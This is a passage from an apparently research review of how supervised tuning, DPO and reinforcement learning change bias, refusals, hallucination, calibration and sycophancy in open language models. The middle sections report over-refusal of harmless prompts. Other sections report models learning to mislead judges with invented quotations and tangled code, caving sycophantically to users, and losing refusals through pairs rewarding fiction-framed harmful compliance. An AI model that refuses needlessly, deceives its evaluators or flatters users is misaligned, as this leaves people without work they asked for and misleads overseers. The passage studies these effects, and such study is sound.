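| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO alone narrowed the gap for both Pythia models, hardly changed it for Llama 7B and widened it for Llama 13B. SFT followed by DPO left three of the four models more biased than their base models. For Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B, the DPO stage added at least as much to the gap as SFT had. The effect of DPO therefore depends on the model it starts from.

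Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, also varied the starting point. They measured covert racial bias in Llama 3 8B by comparing the personality traits it associated with speakers of African American English and of Standard American English. DPO on HH-RLHF shifted these associations by an average of 0.175 when it started from the base model, but by only 0.053 after SFT on a separate instruction dataset. Neither shift removed the overall pattern of bias, nor did two other preference methods. SFT may therefore make a model's associations harder to change later.

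### Stage-by-stage studies of newer models

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, seem to contradict Li and colleagues. They followed OLMo 2 models from the start of pretraining through SFT, DPO and RLVR. In the 1B model, stereotypes emerged within the first 7% of pretraining, and overall bias hardly changed at any later stage.

Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gives to paired sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent, whereas Li and colleagues asked models directly whether they agreed with a stereotype. Tuning could change how a model answers a direct question without changing its underlying associations. If so, the jump from under 40% to over 80% reflects a change in how models respond to users more than an increase in prejudice.

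Research on gender and jobs also suggests that associations from pretraining survive post-training. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found that post-training made models describe more workers as women across occupations, but the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted.

SFT can still change a model's decisions. In a hiring test of Olmo 3 checkpoints, *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that age bias worsened significantly with SFT and hardly changed with DPO or RLVR. SFT also increased the weight the model gave to applicants' qualifications more than the other stages did. These results agree with Li and colleagues' finding on stereotypes, but they come from a single model.

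In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on models that developers had turned from ordinary assistants into reasoning models. They compared different models for each training method, not successive stages of one model. The table shows average percentages with neutral instructions.

| Training | Toxicity | Stereotyped answers | Accuracy on moral questions |
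|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistants | 17.7 | 4.9 | 59.1 |
| SFT on reasoning traces | 41.9 | 4.5 | 25.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 31.4 | 14.4 | 53.3 |
| Distillation from a stronger model | 20.3 | 10.5 | 52.5 |

In these models, SFT did not increase stereotyping, while reinforcement learning nearly tripled it. SFT greatly lowered accuracy on the moral questions, mainly because the SFT models refused to answer 83% of them. Li and colleagues found the opposite on both tests. But the reinforcement learning in these models mostly rewarded correct reasoning rather than answers that people preferred, so its results are weak evidence about RLHF.

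The SFT and distilled models differed by a factor of two in toxicity, even though the two groups share much the same training objective. The distilled models include one that DeepSeek trained by SFT alone. This suggests that the training examples and the starting models caused the difference.

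## Olmo 3 and harmful requests: tracing a loss of refusals

Ai2's tests showed that DPO lowered Olmo 3 Instruct's safety score by three points. Because Ai2 had published every preference pair and the checkpoints from before and after DPO, outsiders could look for the cause. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, traced much of the drop to pairs in which the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused. When they removed 5% of the pairs and repeated DPO, the Olmo 3 models gave fewer harmful answers than before DPO and kept nearly all their gains in reasoning.

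### Predicting what the pairs will teach

Ai2's preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct, part of a collection called Dolci, contain 259,922 pairs, too many to read. Bhalla and colleagues therefore ran the pairs through a model trained with SFT but not DPO, and recorded its internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder to separate this activity into about 65,000 features, many of which are active mainly when the text involves one recognisable concept, such as a refusal.

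The researchers sorted the features into 814 groups and most of the pairs into 512 topics. The topics depended on which concepts appeared in either answer, not on which answer was the chosen one, so the sorting could not build in the result. For each pair and each group of features, they calculated

u = (features active in the chosen answer − features active in the rejected answer) / features in the group

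Suppose a group has ten features related to refusing. If one of them is active in a pair's chosen answer and six are active in the rejected answer, u is −0.5. If u averages −0.3 on one topic and 0 in the rest of the data, the pairs on that topic favour answers that don't refuse, and DPO should weaken refusals there. The comparison with the rest of the data matters because chosen answers may be longer, which would make more features active on every topic.

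To test the predictions, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Ai2's data and compared its answers before and after DPO. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the groups of features changed. A second version of the method, designed to find changes specific to certain kinds of prompt, accounted for 58%. Both tests used prompts from Dolci itself, so they don't measure how well the method predicts answers to unfamiliar requests.

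### Pairs that reward compliance

Many of the harmful pairs present the request as fiction. In an example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), the prompt describes a world without real-world ethics, in which the model is to play a rogue AI that has to find a dealer in a certain substance. The chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses. The trained model learned to comply with this kind of request. Before DPO, it refused when a user asked it, "hypothetically", to describe an illegally modified handgun for a thriller, but after DPO it tried to help.

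Pairs of this kind teach compliance whether or not the request is harmful, so DPO reduced both needless refusals and necessary ones. In one test, Olmo 3 7B answered 89.6% of harmless requests after SFT and 98.0% after DPO.

The way Ai2 built Dolci suggests how such pairs got in. Delta learning always marks the large model's response as preferred, without a judge, so a pair rewards compliance whenever the large model complies with a harmful request and the small one refuses. Using a judge doesn't necessarily prevent this. Ai2 had a model judge Tülu 3's preference data, and refusals weakened even more in Goodfire's reproduction of that recipe. Meta had kept pairs that reward harmful compliance out of its Llama 2 data.

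An earlier Ai2 model, OLMo 2 7B, also had this problem. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* reports that after SFT the model refused some harmful requests with added formatting instructions, but after DPO it complied with them.

### Retraining with the pairs removed or reweighted

To find the pairs responsible, Bhalla and colleagues compared the SFT model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. The difference gave them a "refusal direction". They then gave each answer a refusal score based on how strongly the model's activity pointed in that direction while it processed the answer.

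One fix was to drop the 5% of pairs, about 13,000, in which the rejected answer's refusal score most exceeded the chosen answer's. Another, called reward shaping, kept every pair but changed the DPO loss to

loss = −log σ(z + λ(s_chosen − s_rejected))

where z is the usual DPO difference between the two answers, s is the refusal score and λ is a negative number. Suppose λ is −2 and the chosen answer complies, so that its score is 1 lower than the rejected answer's. The added term is then +2, and the pair's weight in the first training step falls from 0.5 to 0.12. If the chosen answer refuses and scores 1 higher, the term is −2 and the weight rises to 0.88. Reward shaping therefore weakens the pairs that discourage refusals and strengthens those that encourage them.

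The table shows the results in percent. The rate of harmful answers is an average over several safety tests, and accuracy is an average over 17 tests, mostly of reasoning and mathematics.

| Model | Training | Harmful answers | Harmless requests answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | SFT | 12.0 | 89.6 | 54.1 |
| | DPO | 13.2 | 98.0 | 62.9 |
| | DPO without 5% of pairs | 5.8 | 93.2 | 63.3 |
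| | DPO with reward shaping | 1.4 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | SFT | 9.0 | 90.0 | 58.8 |
| | DPO | 14.3 | 100.0 | 69.8 |
| | DPO without 5% of pairs | 5.1 | 97.6 | 68.8 |
| | DPO with reward shaping | 3.4 | 96.4 | 68.9 |
| Tülu 3 70B | SFT | 7.4 | 88.4 | 50.7 |
| | DPO | 19.7 | 97.6 | 62.3 |
| | DPO without 5% of pairs | 5.0 | 94.0 | 62.2 |
| | DPO with reward shaping | 0.3 | 85.6 | 63.1 |

DPO on all the pairs made these three models more likely to give harmful answers than SFT alone, but DPO on 95% of the pairs made them less likely. Since the objective was the same, the loss of refusals came from the data. The fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, recovered less. DPO on all the pairs raised its rate of harmful answers from 15.7% to 21.7%, and dropping 5% of the pairs brought the rate back to 15.6%.

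Dropping the pairs changed accuracy by at most one point, but the share of harmless requests the models answered was 2 to 5 points lower than after ordinary DPO. The filter uses only the answers, so it probably also removes pairs that teach a model not to refuse harmless requests. Even so, the models trained on the filtered pairs did better than the SFT models on all three measures. Reward shaping reduced harmful answers further, but Olmo 3 7B then refused about a fifth of harmless requests, nearly twice as many as after SFT.

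These results may make the fixes look somewhat better than they are. For the smaller models, the researchers tried several settings and reported the best. The accuracy tests don't measure chat quality, which is often what DPO improves most. Olmo 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 go through reinforcement learning after DPO, which could change their refusals again. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the method, which it is building into a product.

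Removing the preference pairs that reward a behavior does not always prevent it. One group of Dolci prompts asks for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The chosen answers describe the scene vividly, while the rejected ones are polite refusals. Llama 3.1 8B was more likely to write such stories after DPO, and removing the prompts made almost no difference. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data, so the model had already learned the behavior, and other pairs about fiction may have strengthened it.

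This kind of tracing requires access to the training data as well as the weights. Ai2 quotes Leon Bergen, one of the Goodfire researchers, as saying "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect. Outsiders could see Llama 2-Chat's needless refusals but could not search Meta's comparison data for the cause.

### Safety examples in supervised tuning

Developers can also teach refusals with SFT alone, using few examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that several popular instruction-tuned models were highly unsafe, and that training that emphasises only helpfulness produces models that follow malicious instructions. Including a few hundred safety demonstrations, 3% of the tuning data, made LLaMA substantially safer without significantly reducing its capability or helpfulness on standard benchmarks. LIMA's training data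 had a smaller share of refusals, which was not enough to make it safe.

However, the models trained on too many safety examples began to refuse safe prompts that superficially resembled unsafe ones. Llama 2-Chat also had this problem, which is called over-refusal or exaggerated safety.

The SFT loss can explain over-refusal. If every training prompt that contains the word "kill" has a refusal as its answer, a model that refuses because of the word gets the same low loss as one that refuses because of a dangerous intention. The loss can favour the second model only if the data also include harmless prompts with the same words, paired with helpful answers. Neither SFT nor DPO on preference pairs can be relied on to teach a distinction that its examples don't show, but DPO can also undo a refusal learned during SFT, because it lowers the probability of rejected answers. Later fine-tuning for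 other purposes can weaken refusals as well.

A safety score therefore means little unless the model is also tested on harmless requests. Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to agree or disagree with 66 statements about personality while disturbing the model's internal activity. Afterwards, none of the six types of attack they tried succeeded more than 6% of the time. But the model also refused 97.3% of harmless prompts designed to look harmful, and a model trained with an earlier version of the technique refused 99.6%.

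### SFT and reinforcement learning for the safety of reasoning models

Models that write out their reasoning can be much less safe than ordinary assistants. On questions about deception, DeepSeek's distilled 7B reasoning model scored 0.35 out of 1 for safety, compared with 0.91 for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary assistant of the same size and architecture. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) tried to make the DeepSeek model and Qwen3 8B safer without harming their reasoning.

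They fine-tuned each model separately on three public sets of safe reasoning traces: SafeChain, R2D-R1 and STAR-1. They also tried a preference method on R2D-R1, and reinforcement learning on the STAR-1 prompts, where an open reward model scored the answers. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 and GPQA, and the percentage of harmful requests refused on AIR-Bench, a safety test based on regulations and company policies.

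| Training | DeepSeek 7B: AIR-Bench | AIME | GPQA | Qwen3 8B: AIR-Bench | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 26 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 40 | 74.2 | 59.5 |
| SFT, SafeChain | 25 | 42.6 | 48.5 | 29 | 67.6 | 57.0 |
| SFT, R2D-R1 | 41 | 39.6 | 46.5 | 43 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| Preferences, R2D-R1 | 41 | 41.7 | 47.9 | 55 | 68.3 | 53.5 |
| SFT, STAR-1 | 59 | 46.9 | 47.5 | 51 | 74.7 | 59.8 |
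| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | 66 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 58 | 75.2 | 58.3 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that SFT gives inconsistent safety gains and harms reasoning, but these effects depend largely on the dataset. SFT on SafeChain or R2D-R1 lowered both models' AIME scores by 4 to 14 points, and SafeChain also made Qwen3 less safe. SFT on STAR-1 made both models safer and left most of their reasoning scores about the same.

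The training method also seems to matter. On R2D-R1, the preference method preserved more reasoning ability than SFT for both models and was at least as safe. On the STAR-1 prompts, reinforcement learning led to a refusal rate 7 points higher than SFT for each model. Its reasoning advantage was small, and with Qwen3 it scored slightly lower than SFT on GPQA. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so a gap of one or two points on that test may be noise.

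Reinforcement learning had two other advantages over SFT. It could use feedback from the reward model, and it trained each model on its own answers instead of another model's. The source of the answers can matter a lot. STAR-1's traces come from DeepSeek-R1, and SFT on them raised the DeepSeek model's average score on another safety test by 0.39. The same training raised the score of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02, although Granite also had less room to improve.

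Jia and colleagues suggest that SFT harms reasoning because it makes a model explore fewer possibilities. They measured how uncertain the DeepSeek model was about its next token at words such as "wait" and "hmm", where it might change course. On AIME problems, this uncertainty fell from 3.12 to 2.73 bits after SFT on STAR-1, but only to 3.00 after reinforcement learning. Yet the SFT model's AIME score did not fall, so exploring less seems to have done little harm on those problems.

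Neither of the study's safety tests measures over-refusal. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on AIR-Bench, so some of reinforcement learning's lead could come from needless refusals like those reward shaping produced in Olmo 3 7B.

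## Factual honesty: hallucination, calibration and persuasive errors

Goodfire could find the preference pairs that weakened Olmo 3's refusals because a refusal is easy to recognise. Examples that lead a model to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) are harder to find because they may all be true. SFT can train a model to give answers it has no basis for, and preference tuning can reward answers that only look right to the judge.

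### New facts in supervised tuning

Gudibande and colleagues argued that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to guess. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S base model and short questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

They first had to find out which questions the model could already answer. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers each time. If none of the 170 answers was right, they counted the fact as unknown. This group made up 36% of the questions. For example, the model's answers to where Benedict is included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County.

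The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had learned them all, and its accuracy on other facts had dropped. A simple equation fits the results well:

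test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, as fractions of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4 points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes.

Training on unknown facts also made the model worse at recalling facts it already had. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered only 56% of the questions that the base model had reliably got right, compared with 98% when the training set contained only such well-known facts. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training data, so training on the locations of obscure places can make a model worse at naming founders.

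Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model had probably learned to give answers it had no basis for, as Gudibande and colleagues had suggested. Ordinary forgetting could also explain part of the loss, because memorising thousands of unfamiliar names changes weights that other facts depend on.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the answers to the unknown half of the training set with "I don't know". The table gives the outcome as percentages of all test questions, calculated from their results.

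| Training answers for unknown facts | Training time | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answers | To the peak | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| The true answers | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | To the peak | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

Wrong answers fell by more than half, but right answers also fell, by 4 to 7 points. So SFT can train a model to respond "I don't know", but only if developers first find out which questions it can't answer correctly.

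The study used a single model, one-line answers and no other tasks. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm in this setting, but a broad instruction set may have no single good stopping point. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took such findings into account for Llama 3 by matching its instruction data to what the model had learned in pretraining.

### FLAME: accurate examples, less accurate models

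In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) examined longer answers and both stages of tuning. In a small initial experiment, they trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies of 500 people and tested it on 183 others. They measured accuracy with FActScore, the percentage of an answer's individual claims that are correct. To get more accurate training examples, they had the base model write them using retrieved documents.

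| Version of Llama 2 7B | Correct claims (%) | Wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1 | 22.0 |
| Base model with documents | 55.4 | 15.9 |
| SFT on the base model's own biographies | 37.9 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 20.7 |
| DPO preferring biographies written with documents to its own | 23.5 | 34.9 |

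Models trained on the more accurate examples were less accurate, and the effect was far worse with DPO. The chosen biographies probably differed from the rejected ones mainly in details that the model could not have supplied. DPO amplified that difference, so the model wrote more such details without the documents.

The delta-learning pairs for Olmo 3 had a similar form, with a strong model's answer preferred to a weak one's, and they improved reasoning. A habit such as checking a result can carry over to new problems, but learning one person's birthplace doesn't help a model work out another person's.

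Lin and colleagues then trained Llama 2 70B as a general assistant. Their ordinary recipe used SFT on 3,200 human-written answers from OpenAssistant, then DPO on the model's own answers, which the SFT model scored for how well they followed the instruction. For prompts that call for facts, they replaced the human answers in SFT with ones the base model had written. They also added DPO pairs chosen by a checker that looked up each claim in retrieved documents.

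The table shows the percentage of correct claims on three sets of prompts. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model to the one from the ordinary recipe.

| SFT | DPO | Biographies | Factual AlpacaEval prompts | FAVA | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 44.7 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 27.1 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 42.3 | 41.6 | 52.9 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary | Factual pairs only | 47.1 | 48.2 | 57.9 | 40.8 |
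| Ordinary | Both kinds of pair | 44.9 | 45.0 | 56.4 | 51.7 |
| Changed | None | 49.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 | 29.1 |
| Changed | Ordinary | 46.3 | 43.9 | 55.0 | 50.4 |
| Changed | Both kinds of pair | 47.9 | 48.7 | 58.9 | 51.2 |

With a few example biographies in its prompt, the base model got 53.1% of its claims right and made 13.5 errors per biography. Ordinary SFT raised the errors to 26.8 and ordinary DPO to 35.0. The number of correct claims rose too, from 15.3 to 21.1 and then 24.6, because the answers got longer. On the factual AlpacaEval prompts, however, ordinary DPO improved accuracy.

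Changing SFT helped most on biographies, while changing DPO helped on all three sets. Making both changes raised accuracy by 6 to 7 points over the ordinary recipe, and GPT-4 rated the answers about as highly. Using factual pairs alone also made the model more accurate, but less helpful.

No version matched the base model's accuracy on biographies. But the base model made only about 29 claims per biography, compared with 54 for the model with both changes, and making more claims requires using less certain facts. The improved model sometimes dealt with this by writing less about obscure people.

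### Wrong answers that persuade

The checker in FLAME could look up each claim, but the judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had little time to check anything.

In the first of their two tasks, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the story. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked and could run it on their own tests.

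Both 7-billion-parameter models went through SFT and then PPO. For the stories, Wen and colleagues tried one reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because the students tended to rely on a few simple tests. The table compares the judges' decisions before and after PPO. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

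| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate (%) | Wrong answers approved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models' accuracy barely improved, but their errors became harder to spot. On the stories, the models invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and they no longer contradicted themselves halfway through an argument. Their faulty programs had a more tangled structure and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless.

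Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's code. Training cut the stories off after about 480 tokens, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened versions lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story at all. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it can only raise its reward by making its answers more convincing.

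They repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with the full stories and a newer base model (Llama 3.1), and let the model reason before answering. PPO now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance. They did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown how persuasive the remaining errors would have been. They did not retrain the programming models either, although about 30% of the problem descriptions had also been cut short.

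Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic for human evaluation. This is reasonable for the judges, who often lack time to read a long document, but a developer has no reason to hide the document from the model. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when both the model and the reward lack the information needed to tell whether an answer is correct, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. In the original study, models rewarded for actual correctness became more accurate and misled the judges far less.

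### Calibration before and after tuning

A model that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if its confidence shows when to doubt it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the probability GPT-4 gave to each option in multiple-choice questions with how often that option was right. The base model was highly calibrated, but the tuned model was much less so. The report also describes large gains after RLHF on TruthfulQA, another measure of honesty. OpenAI did not test SFT separately.

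In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. By this measure, Mistral 7B and the SFT version of Zephyr were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version of Zephyr was significantly worse. Instruction-tuned models from several other families were also often overconfident.

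The training objectives explain why. Suppose a model can learn only that, for a certain kind of question, one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives the two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers favours always giving the first. A KL penalty limits this shift, but with β = 0.1 and a starting probability of 60%, the optimal probability of the first answer is still 92%.

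SFT has this advantage only if training stops before the model overfits, and a calibrated model can still be wrong most of the time. Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration in mathematics, even in base models.

### Learning to say "I don't know"

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argues that teaching a model to admit ignorance requires reinforcement learning. Like Gudibande and colleagues, Goldberg draws on a talk by John Schulman. People who write example answers can't see what the model knows, so they can't avoid including facts it doesn't know. When the model writes its own answer, a judge can penalize made-up facts.

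Open models trained on another model's answers may also learn to decline questions that they could have answered but the teacher model could not.

Goldberg's essay makes an argument about questions that a model must answer from memory. Readers objected that InstructGPT invented more facts after RLHF than after SFT alone. But that test counted facts the model added to a text supplied in the prompt, and Goldberg considers SFT effective for that type of task.

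Goldberg suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for "I don't know" and a strong penalty for a wrong answer. The penalty matters because without it, and with no credit for "I don't know", a guess with a 1% chance of success is still worth making. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −3 and "I don't know" 0, then a model with probability p of being right gains from answering only if

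p − 3(1 − p) > 0

which means only if p is above 75%. A model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it, so Goldberg proposes a little SFT first to introduce the phrase.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The size of the reward controlled the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. SFT on abstaining could also help if applied carefully.

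A fixed reward sets the same confidence threshold for every user, but a doctor may want a higher one than someone playing a quiz. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to follow a threshold stated in the prompt, and reports that an earlier attempt failed to produce different behaviour at different thresholds.

Another approach, RLCR, trains the model to state a confidence with each answer. A suitable penalty is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 60% of the time has an average penalty of 0.24 if it says 60%, and 0.40 if it claims to be certain. *CalibraRL* (2026) instead adjusts the reward for abstaining according to how often the model's other answers to the same question are right. In a system that also searches for documents, it reduced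 calibration error by an average of 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions.

These methods reduce the problem but still leave some errors and some needless abstentions. They work most easily on questions with a known answer. A biography or a piece of advice contains many claims, and a program can't check them against an answer key.

### Judges who can tell

The evidence supports half of Goldberg's argument, that the model's own answers matter. In the biography experiment, DPO helped with pairs the model had written and did great harm with better-informed ones. But SFT can use the same information. Gekhman and colleagues sampled the model to decide where to put "I don't know", and FLAME's improved SFT used answers from the base model. The practical advantage of reinforcement learning is that it samples the model throughout training. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million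 answers to sort their questions, and a developer would have to repeat this for each new base model.

Whether RLHF teaches a model to guess or to admit ignorance also depends on the judges. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right, judges approve every correct answer, and "I don't know" scores 0.5 against 1 for an approved answer. If the judges also approve 65% of wrong answers, as they did for one of Wen and colleagues' models after PPO, a guess scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.72 on average, so training favours guessing. If they approve only 10% of wrong answers, a guess scores 0.28 and training favours admitting ignorance. Real judges may give less than half credit for admitting uncertainty, since Chatbot Arena voters slightly disfavoured answers that did so. They may also reward agreement with the user.

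FLAME met this condition by giving its checker documents, and the abstention experiments generally meet it by using questions with known answers. Most open recipes take their preferences from a language model without reference documents or, in delta learning, use no judge. A judge without documents can penalise an invented fact only if it has learned the correct one, and it is least likely to have done so for the obscure questions on which the assistant is also guessing.

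## Sycophancy measured at every stage of open models

Sycophancy is usually blamed on RLHF, because judges who can't check an answer may prefer one that agrees with the user, and a model trained on their preferences would learn to agree. Between August and November 2026, four groups of researchers tested this explanation by measuring sycophancy at successive stages of training in open models. One group attributed sycophancy to DPO, another concluded that DPO was mostly not responsible, and the other two divided sycophancy into parts with different origins. Their measurements largely agree, however, where they tested the same checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3.

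### Evidence before 2026

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) review earlier work in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. The usual explanation of sycophancy draws heavily on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading assistants on four kinds of task. They also found that, in the human judgements in HH-RLHF, whether an answer matched the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) added a mathematical argument that optimising against a learned reward can amplify such a bias.

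Other results suggested that sycophancy arises in earlier stages of training. Perez, Ringer and colleagues found in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions a user had stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Wei and colleagues (2023) found the same tendency in Google's larger PaLM base models, and found that instruction tuning increased it. But when the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models in 2023, the models showed little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users.

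These studies measured different behaviours. Perez and colleagues put an opinion in the prompt and checked whether the model echoed it. Other researchers let the model answer a factual question and then objected to its answer. Few studies compared successive checkpoints of one model, because few developers had published them.

### Caving on facts in Olmo 3 7B

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. After each correct answer, the user objected without offering an alternative. They worded the objection in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to claims that a textbook or an expert disagreed, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

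Olmo 3 7B Instruct caved in 12.5% of cases after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning. The DPO model's rate ranged from 0% to 92% depending on the wording.

To find the cause, Blank and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint again in several ways. About half of Ai2's preference pairs were delta-learning pairs, with a preferred answer from Qwen 3 32B and a rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 had judged answers from a pool of 23 models.

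| Further training of the SFT checkpoint | Caved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| DPO on all pairs | 31.6 |
| DPO on the judged pairs | 21.1 |
| DPO on the delta-learning pairs | 38.1 |
| DPO on the delta-learning pairs, reversed | 0.6 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3 |

(The paper's main text gives 35% for the delta-learning pairs, but its full table gives 38.1%.)

The last row compares the two objectives fairly directly. SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did, even though SFT's learning rate was five times as high. Six other methods that learn from both good and bad answers all gave rates of 32% or more. So the rejected answers, which SFT ignores, account for much of the increase.

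### How a trait passes through neutral pairs

Nothing in the pairs openly rewards giving in to the user. Only 4% contain more than one turn, and only 11 pairs involve a user correcting a fact. In those 11, both answers complied with the user's request and differed only in quality. Blank and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 check every pair for agreement with the user's beliefs. The chosen answers agreed 5.9% of the time and the rejected ones 6.4%. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one in only 10.6% of cases, so on the surface the data favor correcting the user.

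The explanation that the researchers propose depends on who wrote the answers. Suppose model C wrote every chosen answer and model R every rejected one. Given two answers, A and B, the best guess about which was chosen depends on which model was more likely to write each of them:

P(A was chosen) = σ(log(p_C(A) / p_R(A)) − log(p_C(B) / p_R(B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with log(p_C/p_R) as the reward. DPO fits its own implicit reward to the same labels, so it favours whatever C does more often than R, which can include habits no judge considered.

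In Blank and colleagues' test, Qwen 3 32B caved 13.6% of the time and Qwen 3 0.6B caved 0.6% of the time, a ratio of 22.5 when calculated from the unrounded rates. The natural log of this ratio is about 3.1. It would be 0 if the two models caved equally often, and −3.1 if the models were swapped in the ratio.

The formula for the RLHF optimum gives a rough estimate of this reward's strength. The log-ratio for standing firm is log(0.864/0.994), or about −0.1, so caving has an advantage of 3.25. With β at 1, this multiplies the odds of caving by about 26. Starting from 12.5%, the rate would rise to 79%, or fall to about 0.6% with the labels reversed. The measured rates were 38.1% and 0.6%. The agreement on the second figure is probably luck, because Ai2 used a different β and a length-adjusted loss. The calculation also assumes that a reward learned from ordinary answers carries over to arguments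 with a user, which the pairs rarely contain.

To test the idea more widely, the researchers trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the students gave in. The table shows some of these pairs, with each teacher's rate in brackets. The log-ratios are calculated from those rates.

| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | Log-ratio | Student caved (%) |
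|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B (13.6) | Qwen 3 0.6B (0.6) | 3.1 | 38.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1) | 0.5 | 17.9 |
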